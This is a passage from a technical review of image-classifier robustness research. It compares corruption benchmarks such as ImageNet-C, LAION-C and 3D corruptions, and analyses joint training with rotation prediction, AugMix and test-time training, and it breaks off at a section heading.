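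Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C but differ by 4.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar. Patch Gaussian improved results on ImageNet-C mostly because it resembles the noise corruptions in that benchmark, and little of the improvement carried over to ImageNet-C-bar. Methods that alter images in more varied ways kept over half of their improvement, so networks trained with them did learn something more general.

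Even then, the improvement can come from very few corruptions. AutoAugment helped mainly on the checkerboard and one type of noise. On the other eight corruptions, its error was 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning would not have revealed this, because they are too similar to the 15 in the test.

This objection probably applies less to joint training with rotation prediction, because rotating an image by 90 degrees produces nothing like noise or fog, but Mintun and colleagues did not test this method. A fair comparison would still have to use the same augmentation for the jointly trained network and its baseline.

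### Corruptions that use the depth of the scene

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat sheet, so its fog and blur affect near and distant objects alike. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed 20 corruptions, most of which take distance into account. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

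$R(x)$ is the clean pixel, $A$ the light from the fog, $d(x)$ the distance to the camera and $\beta$ the density of the fog. With $\beta=0.1$ per metre, 61% of the light from a dog 5 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 5% from a tree 30 metres away. For focus blur, the program splits the scene into depth layers and blurs each one according to its distance from the part in focus. For motion blur, it converts the picture into a cloud of 3D points and combines the views along a moving camera's path, so near objects smear more than distant ones.

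ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used estimates from MiDaS, a network that predicts depth from a single picture. They checked this substitution on 1,280 images with known depth. A test network's errors on images made with estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth. They also compared their focus blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial editing program, and found a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched After Effects less well.

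This is only indirect evidence of realism, because After Effects is itself a simulation and the test network estimated surface orientation instead of classifying objects.

Classifier results on the ImageNet version of the benchmark were broadly similar to those on ImageNet-C. But ANT, which had a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, only matched it on the 3D corruptions, and combining DeepAugment with AugMix helped less than it had on ImageNet-C. The same methods had also been less effective on ImageNet-C-bar.

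Kar and colleagues also measured how strongly errors on one corruption correlate with errors on another. The average correlation was 0.32 between pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions and 0.30 between an ImageNet-C corruption and a 3D one. The 3D corruptions therefore differ from the ImageNet-C corruptions about as much as those differ from each other. They add variety but hardly test a separate kind of robustness.

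### LAION-C and models trained on web images

Large image models now learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, such as those in the LAION collections. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer works for these models. Its corruptions are supposed to be new to the classifier, but the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score might show only that the model had seen similar images in training.

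Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five severities:

- Mosaic: small tiles, each replaced by a piece of another picture with a similar average colour. The tiles grow from 4 to 28 pixels across.
- Vertical lines: the picture redrawn as short coloured strokes.
- Glitched: regions of the picture shifted sideways and the colour channels pulled apart.
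- Luminance checkerboard: a 14 by 14 grid whose cells are alternately lighter and darker.
- Geometric shapes: 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars, which cover 62% of the object at level 1 and 93% at level 5.
- Stickers: 100 to 1,200 small patches from other pictures, which cover 66% to 92% of the object.

They applied these to 4,368 ImageNet validation images, which gave 131,040 test images. They also merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, so that people could take the same test. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

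Nineteen students classified pictures in a darkened laboratory. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students practised on clean images and on distortions that did not appear in the real test, so they could not get used to the test distortions in advance. Each student then classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 answers.

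| Accuracy (%) | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA giant | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 large | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
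| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The two EVA models are large vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. They beat the best person by more than 11 points on average. (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current chat models.)

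The "best person" row combines the best individual result on each distortion. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each one. With more participants, the best human scores would probably have been higher.

Nearly all of the models' lead also comes from luminance, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, EVA-02 averaged 63.3% and the best people averaged 64.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise covered objects partly from the background visible between the stickers. The EVA models learned by filling in hidden parts of images, so objects covered by shapes or stickers may not have been entirely new to them.

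The models' mistakes differed from people's. Li and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same images. Kappa between models and people was at most about 0.45.

To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, the researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. The starting scores for shapes and stickers are less certain because the reported results are inconsistent. For shapes, the main results give 64.4%, but the breakdown by severity averages 12.3%. For stickers, the corresponding figures are 24.6% and 45.4%.

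### Whether exposure explains the high scores

The fine-tuning experiment shows that exposure to a distortion can greatly raise accuracy. It is harder to establish whether exposure on the web explains the high scores on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues searched LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Training on web images therefore exposes models to such corruptions, and the mixture of impulse noise and motion blur suggests that a few examples might be enough to raise accuracy. But the presence of these pictures in LAION does not show that they contributed to the high scores.

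Li and colleagues also note that large models do well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. They take difficulty as a sign of distance from the training data, but grant that a model may do well on a test because it generalises well. A bigger problem is that they tuned LAION-C to be hard, so that at level 5 either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess.

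LAION-C is also hard for networks without web-scale training. The ResNet-50 in the table, trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9% with 16 classes to choose from. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ResNet-50 scored about 39% on ImageNet-C with 1,000 classes. LAION-C would evidently be the harder test even if exposure played no part.

Their remaining comparison uses the Fréchet inception distance instead of accuracy. It measures how far apart two image collections are by comparing summaries of their features. The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is decent evidence that LAION-C is less like web images than ImageNet-C is, but it doesn't show how much a model gains from ImageNet-C being closer to them.

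A result from Mintun and colleagues counts against a large effect. They tested a ResNeXt-101 that had first learned from about a billion Instagram images. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar, which is 20.0 and 18.5 points lower than that of the ordinary ResNet-50. If the lead had come mainly from familiarity with blur and compression, it should have shrunk much more on the stranger corruptions, as Patch Gaussian's did. (The comparison is rough, since the ResNeXt is a larger network and Instagram's filters may resemble some of the new corruptions.)

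Model rankings on LAION-C were also broadly similar to those on ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, Kendall's tau between accuracy on the two benchmarks was 0.66, which means about 83% of pairs of models were in the same order on both.

The evidence that ImageNet-C scores have bunched together is therefore stronger than the evidence that exposure to such corruptions in training is the cause. A direct test would be to train the same model on a web collection with and without its blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, and compare the results on ImageNet-C.

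### Effective robustness on new photographs

All of these benchmarks alter existing pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to such changes predicts robustness to *natural shifts*, meaning unaltered photographs from a different source. One test set was ImageNetV2, built earlier by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. Models typically do worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on both.

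More accurate models generally do better on any new test set, so Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to 78 models with standard training, which predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on the original one. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is its distance above that curve:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

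If standard models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet usually reach 64% on the new set, a model with 76% on ImageNet and 66% on the new set has an effective robustness of 2 points. A model with 80% and 66% may have none, because its higher ImageNet accuracy could explain the better result.

A model can have positive effective robustness even if it is less accurate than other models on both standard and shifted images. On one set of video frames, networks trained on adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. Taori and colleagues therefore consider a method useful only if it also raises accuracy on the shifted images.

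"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 models for effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what a model's standard ImageNet accuracy predicts. Many had high effective robustness on image corruptions, but this barely predicted their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so effective robustness on corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation on ImageNetV2. For effective robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Only training on much more data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. Among high-accuracy models, the best on ImageNetV2 were about 2 points more accurate than predicted, and one trained on 300 million images was slightly less accurate than predicted.

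Differences this small left little to predict, which may have kept the correlation low. ImageNetV2 also has the same kind of photographs as ImageNet, with no particular noise or blur, so a network gains little there from handling noise well.

### Drawings, real blur and French shopfronts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) disputed an early version of these findings using new test sets. One of them, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Taori and colleagues confirmed that this combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Training on synthetically altered images can therefore improve robustness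 to a natural shift, here one that changes textures.

Exposure to similar images in training is easier to see on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has plenty of art. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet reduced its error by only 1.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift at all for the Instagram models.

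"The Many Faces of Robustness" made its closest comparison between a synthetic corruption and its natural counterpart with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. ImageNet-C's four blurs and the real blur ranked the training methods similarly, with DeepAugment plus AugMix best on both and training on adversarial images worst. But DeepAugment with AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error from 65% to 45% on the synthetic blurs and only from 58.7% to 51.7% on the real photographs, about a third as many percentage points.

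Augmentation did little against other shifts. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on new ones from the same region and 56.7% on French ones. The four augmentation methods that Hendrycks and colleagues tried gave errors between 55.4% and 59.3% on the French shopfronts. French shops have different architecture and designs, which noise or distorted textures do not imitate.

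Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree because their natural test sets resemble the synthetic corruptions to different degrees. This fits the results well, since corruption scores partly predicted performance on images with real blur but hardly predicted it on images from a new country.

### A more balanced list of corruptions

A better choice of corruptions might predict natural shifts more accurately. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, objected that ImageNet-C has three noises and four blurs but no rotations, shifts or covered objects. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), they proposed a way to detect such duplication. For corruptions 1 and 2, they train one network on each and compare both with an ordinary network:

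$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \tfrac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}.$$

$R$ is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The subscript is the test corruption, and the superscript is the training corruption, or 0 if there was none. Each fraction divides the benefit of training on the other corruption by the benefit of training on the test corruption itself.

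In their 2019 results, an ordinary network had a ratio of 0.81 on Gaussian noise and 0.87 on speckle noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised both to 0.98, and training on speckle noise raised them to 0.97 and 0.99. The overlap is therefore (0.11/0.12 + 0.16/0.17)/2, or 0.93, so a benchmark with both noises nearly counts the same ability twice.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, used these scores to sort 40 corruptions into six categories. They then drew thousands of random benchmarks and compared 21 models' accuracy losses on them with the losses on natural test sets. One of these test sets, ObjectNet, shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The average correlation with ObjectNet was 0.695 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories, 0.757 for those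 with one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.796 for those with three from each. The pattern was the same for ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2.

These correlations are not comparable with Taori and colleagues' 0.24, because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy. They state that their models had comparable clean accuracy, but those models range from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 trained on extra data. Better models may simply lose less accuracy on every test. Variety seems to improve a corruption benchmark, but the study does not show whether a balanced one predicts anything beyond ordinary accuracy.

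### What ImageNet-C can still distinguish

By 2025, large models commonly reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with about 39% for the original ResNet-50. Li and colleagues found 40 models at 60% or above, and reported that accuracy fell only slightly as corruption severity increased. The 1,000-class benchmark still leaves room for improvement, but on the 16-class version the scores of large models have levelled off and no longer separate them well.

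LAION-C probably separates LAION-trained models better than other benchmarks do, but by less than one of its headline comparisons suggests. Across nine such models, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, against roughly 10 on other benchmarks. Four LAION-trained models with published averages range only from 36.4% to 57.3%, so much of the 27 points must come from differences between corruption severities rather than between models.

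ImageNet-C remains more informative for networks that learn only from ImageNet, because researchers know what the training images contain. Changing only the training method lowered a ResNet-50's error from 58.1% to 41.0%, a range wide enough to compare methods. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also adapted ImageNet-C's matched clean and corrupted images to test whether removing a concept from a model's internal representation has side effects.

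## How joint training with rotation prediction works and what it gained

Hendrycks and colleagues' version of joint training adds one small output layer and one extra loss to an ordinary classifier. It raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 4.6 points. Researchers still don't fully know why it helps. One method that alters the training images has raised accuracy by more than three times as much on the same kind of network.

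### One network with two output layers

Hendrycks and colleagues used a 40-2 Wide ResNet, a residual network with 40 layers and twice the usual number of channels. Its feature layers produce a list of numbers for each image, called the *penultimate vector*. The ordinary output layer turns this vector into ten class probabilities. Joint training adds a second output layer, or *head*, which turns the same vector into four probabilities, one for each rotation.

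Each training step uses four copies of every image, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the network's rotation head predicts the rotation of each copy. The classification head learns only from upright images. Each head adjusts to its own loss, while the shared layers below adjust to both, so they have to produce features that suit both tasks.

The classifier doesn't use the rotation head after training, so classifying an image takes the same compute as with the plain baseline, but training takes much more. Moon, Kim and Heo (2022), in *Tailoring Self-Supervision for Supervised Learning*, reproduced the method on CIFAR-10 and passed 25 million images through the network, compared with 5 million for ordinary training. The factor of five is consistent with using one upright image for classification and four copies for rotation prediction.

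### The loss for one image

For an image $x$ with class label $y$, the network minimises

$$L=\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(y,\,p(y\mid x)\big)+\lambda\cdot\frac14\sum_{r}\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(r,\,p_{\text{rot}}(r\mid R_r(x))\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $R_r(x)$ is the image rotated by $r$ degrees, and $p_{\text{rot}}$ is the output of the rotation head. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the rotation task counts, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training.

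Suppose that the image shows a dog and the classification head gives "dog" a probability of 0.60. The classification loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Suppose also that the rotation head gives the correct rotation these probabilities:

| Copy | Probability of the correct rotation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 180° | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 270° | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The four losses average 0.52. With $\lambda=0.5$, the total loss is 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.77, and about a third of it comes from the rotation task.

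Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 in their experiments with adversarial attacks and wrong labels, but their paper gives no value for the corruption experiment, so someone repeating it from the paper alone would have to guess. The choice isn't obvious, because in another experiment, on detecting unfamiliar images, they summed the four rotation losses without dividing by four. That amounts to $\lambda=4$, which in the example would make the rotation task 80% of the total loss.

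### Results on CIFAR-10-C

The corruption experiment compares the plain baseline with joint training on CIFAR-10-C. Both networks had the same architecture and training settings, with random cropping and mirroring as the only augmentation. The averages cover all five severities and 19 corruptions, so they include the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. (Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune on those four.)

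| | Plain baseline | Joint training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 94.7 | 95.5 | +0.8 |
| Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | 72.3 | 76.9 | +4.6 |
| Difference | 22.4 | 18.6 | −3.8 |

Accuracy rose by 11.6 points on Gaussian noise, 11.4 on glass blur, 8.9 each on contrast and shot noise, and 4.2 on frost. These five gains make up just over half of the total improvement. Accuracy on the other 14 corruptions rose by an average of about 3 points. JPEG compression was the only corruption on which accuracy fell, and the drop was slight.

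The average gives noise a good deal of weight. Four of the 19 corruptions that Hendrycks and colleagues list are kinds of noise, and they overlap so much that a network that improves on one probably improves on all four.

Joint training reduced the error on clean images from 5.3% to 4.5% and the error on corrupted images from 27.7% to 23.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy hides the benefit of joint training because it barely changes. The change is small in percentage points, but the two errors fell by nearly the same proportion, 15% on clean images and 17% on corrupted ones. The network may simply have become a somewhat better classifier in general, with more errors to remove on the corrupted images. The clean result is also less certain, because a difference of 0.8 points is 80 test images and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs for this experiment.

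The corruption experiment did not include ImageNet-C, so it did not test larger images or finer classes. A disabled table in a public draft of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues suggests that the gain may be smaller with finer classes. The table, which is absent from the published version, lists corrupted accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 47.2% for ordinary training and 47.5% for joint training, a gain of 0.3 points compared with 4.6. This is weak evidence because the numbers may come from an unfinished experiment.

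### Rotated images without the rotation task

Joint training also shows the network many more images than ordinary training, and the extra images might help by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this by training the baseline to classify rotated images, with no rotation head. Average accuracy on corrupted images fell from 72.3% to 63.7%, so rotated images alone are evidently not enough to improve robustness.

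The size of the fall is less surprising given how much rotation affects a classifier. Moon and colleagues found that a network trained on upright CIFAR-10 images kept only 58% of its accuracy on rotated ones. A network that has to recognise upside-down trucks as trucks uses some of its capacity on a task that isn't in the test.

They also distinguished three ways of using rotation. A network can classify rotated images without predicting the rotation, give the same rotated image to both heads, or classify upright images and predict rotation from separate copies, as in joint training. On clean CIFAR-10 images, their baseline had an accuracy of 95.01%. Accuracy fell to 92.76% when the network classified rotated images without predicting the rotation, and to 93.38% when both heads received the same rotated image. A reimplementation that feeds rotated images to the classification head would therefore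 probably lose accuracy, even with the same loss terms.

The augmentation test removed the rotation labels and also made classification harder, so it does not separate the effects of these two changes. A closer control would keep the classification images upright and train the second head on another task with the same rotated copies.

### Attacks, wrong labels and unfamiliar images

The same paper reports gains on three other problems. When Hendrycks and colleagues added rotation prediction to training on adversarial images, accuracy under attack rose by 5.6 points. When some training labels were wrong, average error on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.6 points. In detecting images from outside the training classes, the probability that an outlier gets a higher anomaly score than an ordinary image rose by 4.8 points. The last two results are less direct evidence for joint training, because the network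 in the label experiment first learned rotation prediction alone for 100 passes through the data, and the outlier detector still uses the rotation head at test time. The gain under attack was half as large when Moon and colleagues repeated that experiment, with accuracy rising from 46.5% to 49.3%.

### Whether rotation prediction teaches a network to use shape

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a picture of a zebra. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they look much the same upside down, so a network has to use the animal's shape to tell whether it is upright. In their draft, they call this "a possible reason" for the gains under attack. If noise and blur destroy fine texture before outlines, a network that relies on shape should also do better on corrupted images.

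The individual results only partly fit this. Accuracy rose most on Gaussian noise and glass blur, which damage texture. But joint training did slightly worse on JPEG compression, which also removes fine detail.

The reviewers at NeurIPS 2019, where the paper appeared, weren't convinced either. In the published reviews, one still found it unclear after the authors' reply why predicting rotations helps, and asked whether other self-supervised tasks would work too. Another wondered whether rotated images give the network blurrier features, which would help it classify blurred images. The reviewers' main concern was the lack of a theoretical justification, but NeurIPS accepted the paper for its experimental results.

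The explanation holds only if predicting rotation requires using the object's shape, the classification head uses whatever shape information the shared layers then contain, and using shape makes a classifier more robust. All three conditions are open to doubt.

A network can often tell which way up a photograph is from the sky at the top or the ground at the bottom, without using the object's outline. In a related objection, Moon and colleagues argue that rotation prediction has easy clues of its own, such as location and orientation, and that it draws on roughly the same parts of the image as classification does. If so, the second task would add less new information than the zebra example suggests.

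The closest test of shape use comes from Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. A network's *shape bias* is the share of its answers that match the shape, out of all that match either the shape or the texture. They trained networks only to predict rotation, froze the convolutional layers and trained new classification layers on top.

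| Shape bias (%) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with class labels | 28.2 | 19.5 |
| Features from rotation prediction | 47.0 | 32.3 |

The comparison is approximate because the rows come from different experiments in their paper. Rotation prediction seems to shift networks towards shape by 13 to 19 points, but both networks still classified images by texture more often than by shape. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) similarly reports that most self-supervised networks share the strong texture bias of ordinary ones.

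These networks learned their features from rotation alone. In joint training, the same layers also learn from the class labels, so the shift towards shape may well be smaller. Hermann and colleagues also found that a network's hidden layers can contain information about shape that its classifications hardly reflect. A jointly trained network could therefore use shape to predict rotation but still classify by texture.

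The link from shape bias to robustness is no more certain. Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7% only by adding Gaussian noise to half of its training images, almost as much as rotation prediction did. Learning to cope with noise may therefore make a network rely more on shape, so a correlation between shape bias and robustness would not show which causes the other. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, note that large-scale evaluations have since contradicted several explanations of robustness based on such biases.

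The second task may also act as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting the details of its training set too closely. Hendrycks and colleagues describe self-supervision as a strong regulariser. In *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (2023), Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues used the same kind of rotation head on medical images and found that the networks' confidence matched their accuracy better. They examined the networks' weights and internal features, and attribute the improvement to implicit regularisation. Their experiments measured confidence rather than accuracy on corrupted images, so the results show only that regularisation is a plausible explanation for the gain in robustness.

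An auxiliary task that can be solved from texture should help much less than rotation prediction if the benefit comes from learning shape, whereas it might help about as much if the benefit comes from regularisation. Hendrycks and colleagues did not run that comparison in the corruption experiment or measure the shape bias of their jointly trained network, so the shape explanation is a reasonable guess that they did not test.

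### Other training methods on the same network

*AugMix* is the most useful comparison, because it has the same first author and includes results for a 40-2 Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C. The method makes each altered training image in a few steps:

1. A program applies one to three random operations, such as a small rotation or a shift, to the image. It does this three times, which gives three altered versions.
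2. It blends the three versions with random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original image, again with a random weight, so that the picture doesn't drift too far from a real photograph.

The network learns to classify the original image, and an extra loss penalises it for giving different answers on the original and on two such blends. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the three sets of class probabilities and $M$ is their average, this loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

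$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_3\|M]\big).$$

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If there are only two classes and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.5 and 0.4 on the two blends, the average prediction is 0.6. The three predictions have a mean KL divergence of 0.11 from that average. The mean would be zero if all three agreed.

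| Training of a 40-2 Wide ResNet | Corruptions averaged | Plain baseline's error (%) | Error with the method (%) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 15 | 26.9 | 27.1 | −0.2 |
| Cutout | 15 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | 15 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 0.7 |
| AutoAugment | 15 | 26.9 | 23.9 | 3.0 |
| Joint training | 19 | 27.7 | 23.1 | 4.6 |
| Mixup | 15 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 4.6 |
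| AugMix | 15 | 26.9 | 11.2 | 15.7 |

(Cutout blanks out a square of the image, CutMix fills part of it from another image, and Mixup blends two whole images. AutoAugment ran here without the operations that overlap with the test corruptions.)

Joint training did about as well as Mixup, and AugMix reduced the error by more than three times as much as either. The different lists of corruptions cannot explain the gap between AugMix and joint training. For joint training to match AugMix on the 15 standard corruptions, its error on the four extra ones would have to average about 68%. The two plain baselines are also within a percentage point of each other, which suggests that the lists are about equally hard.

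AugMix also doesn't need more computation per image than joint training, at least when counted by passes through the network. It processes three versions of each image, while joint training processes five by Moon and colleagues' count.

Some of AugMix's advantage may come from its blended images resembling the test corruptions. In Mintun and colleagues' ImageNet test, AugMix kept 60% of its improvement on dissimilar corruptions. If it kept the same share here, it would still gain about 9 points, twice as much as joint training gained on the original corruptions. None of these studies measured how much of its gain joint training would keep on dissimilar corruptions.

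More recent methods also improve on ordinary training without any work at test time. Early in training, a method by Yang and colleagues compares how each filter in the network's first stage responds to clean and corrupted versions of the same images. It keeps the half of the filters whose responses change least and replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept, for example flipped or with their channels shuffled. This added about 0.01% to the training time of the passes in which it ran.

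On ImageNet-C, the method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 72.4%, and that of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix from 72.8% to 68.1%. Clean accuracy fell by a little over one point in each case. On ImageNet-C-bar, the ordinary network improved only from 79.4% to 78.2%, and the AugMix network got slightly worse, from 74.8% to 75.4%. The ImageNet-C results show that a second training method can add to AugMix's gain on that benchmark. The eight benchmarks did not include CIFAR-10-C, so these results can't be used to rank the method against joint training.

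### What joint training is a strong baseline for

Joint training is a good control for test-time training, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how its accuracy compares with other methods.

Joint training is a weak standard for corruption robustness in general. On nearly the same test, a fixed network trained with AugMix had an error about 12 points lower than the jointly trained one. Sun and colleagues' own version of joint training gained less over its baseline, 1.3 points at level 5. If a test-time method beats joint training by a few points, that shows updating helps, but the method could still have a much higher error than a network that never updates.

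A more demanding comparison would train one network with both AugMix and rotation prediction and test it with and without updates. It isn't clear how much the rotation task would add to AugMix. Moon and colleagues tried a variant in which the network predicts the rotation of one patch of the image. On clean ImageNet images, this added 0.5 to 0.8 points to the accuracy of networks trained with Mixup, AutoAugment or a similar method, and nothing to one trained with CutMix. They suggest that the rotated patch and the patch that CutMix pastes in sometimes overlap and interfere.

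## Test-time training and its comparison with joint training

Joint training stops using the rotation head once training is over. Test-time training goes on using it, because predicting rotations gives the network something to learn from on images without class labels. The method first appeared in *Test-Time Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which Sun and colleagues revised and retitled for a 2020 conference. (Recent papers such as *ViT^3* use the same name for a kind of network architecture, which is a different technique.)

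### A network in the shape of a Y

The network begins with shared layers, whose parameters are $\theta_e$, and then splits into a classification branch ($\theta_m$) and a rotation branch ($\theta_s$). In Hendrycks and colleagues' version of joint training, each branch is a single output layer. Sun and colleagues split the network earlier, so each branch has its own last group of layers. Their 26-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 splits after the second of three groups, and their 18-layer residual network for ImageNet splits after the third of four.

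Training minimises the sum of the classification loss $l_m$ and the rotation loss $l_s$ over the $n$ training images:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\Big].$$

The two losses count equally, and both change the shared layers. For each test image, the program then does the following:

1. It makes a batch of copies of the image, with the same random cropping and mirroring as in training, and rotates them.
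2. It computes the rotation loss on the batch and moves the shared layers' parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.
3. In the standard version, it repeats steps 1 and 2 with fresh copies until it has taken ten steps. The online version takes only one.
4. It classifies the image with the updated shared layers and the unchanged classification branch.
5. The standard version then restores the original parameters. The online version keeps the new ones as the starting point for the next image.

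Each step multiplies the gradient of the rotation loss (its slope with respect to each parameter) by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. The learning rate is 0.001, the same as in the last phase of training.

Sun and colleagues also tried updating the rotation branch along with the shared layers, and the difference was negligible. With a single step, updating the branch can't change the prediction, because the updated branch only affects later steps. *Test-Time Training for Speech Enhancement* (2025) uses the same Y-shaped design to clean up noisy recordings.

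### Joint training is the same model with no steps

If the program skips steps 1 to 3, it classifies the image with the jointly trained network unchanged. Joint training is therefore test-time training with zero updates, and we can test both methods with the same trained network.

The public code for the ImageNet tests, *ttt_imagenet_release*, includes a script called *script_test.py*. For each corruption, the script loads a saved network and tests it without updates, then reloads the same saved network and tests it with updates, so any difference in accuracy must come from the updates.

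The comparison between joint training and the plain baseline is less reliable because the two networks are trained separately. Part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs, and the published tables give a single figure for each network. *MT3* (2021) later used the same three-way comparison with a different auxiliary task, again with a fixed jointly trained network as a control.

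### The cost of updating

Sun and colleagues estimate that test-time training is slower than ordinary testing by a factor of

$$2\times\text{batch size}\times\text{number of steps}.$$

The 2 presumably stands for the forward pass that computes the loss and the backward pass that computes the gradient. *script_test.py* uses batches of 64 copies, so the formula gives a factor of 1,280 for the standard version and 128 for the online version. A GPU can process the copies in parallel, so the actual delay would probably be shorter.

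Sun and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation, neither of which they tested thoroughly. One is to update only on images with a high rotation loss. About 80% of their test images fell below the threshold they used, and the other 20% included most of the images the network misclassified. Skipping the 80% would cut the average computation for updating to about a fifth. The other is to replace the ten small steps with one step at a learning rate of 0.01, which worked almost as well in preliminary tests.

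### Results at the highest severity

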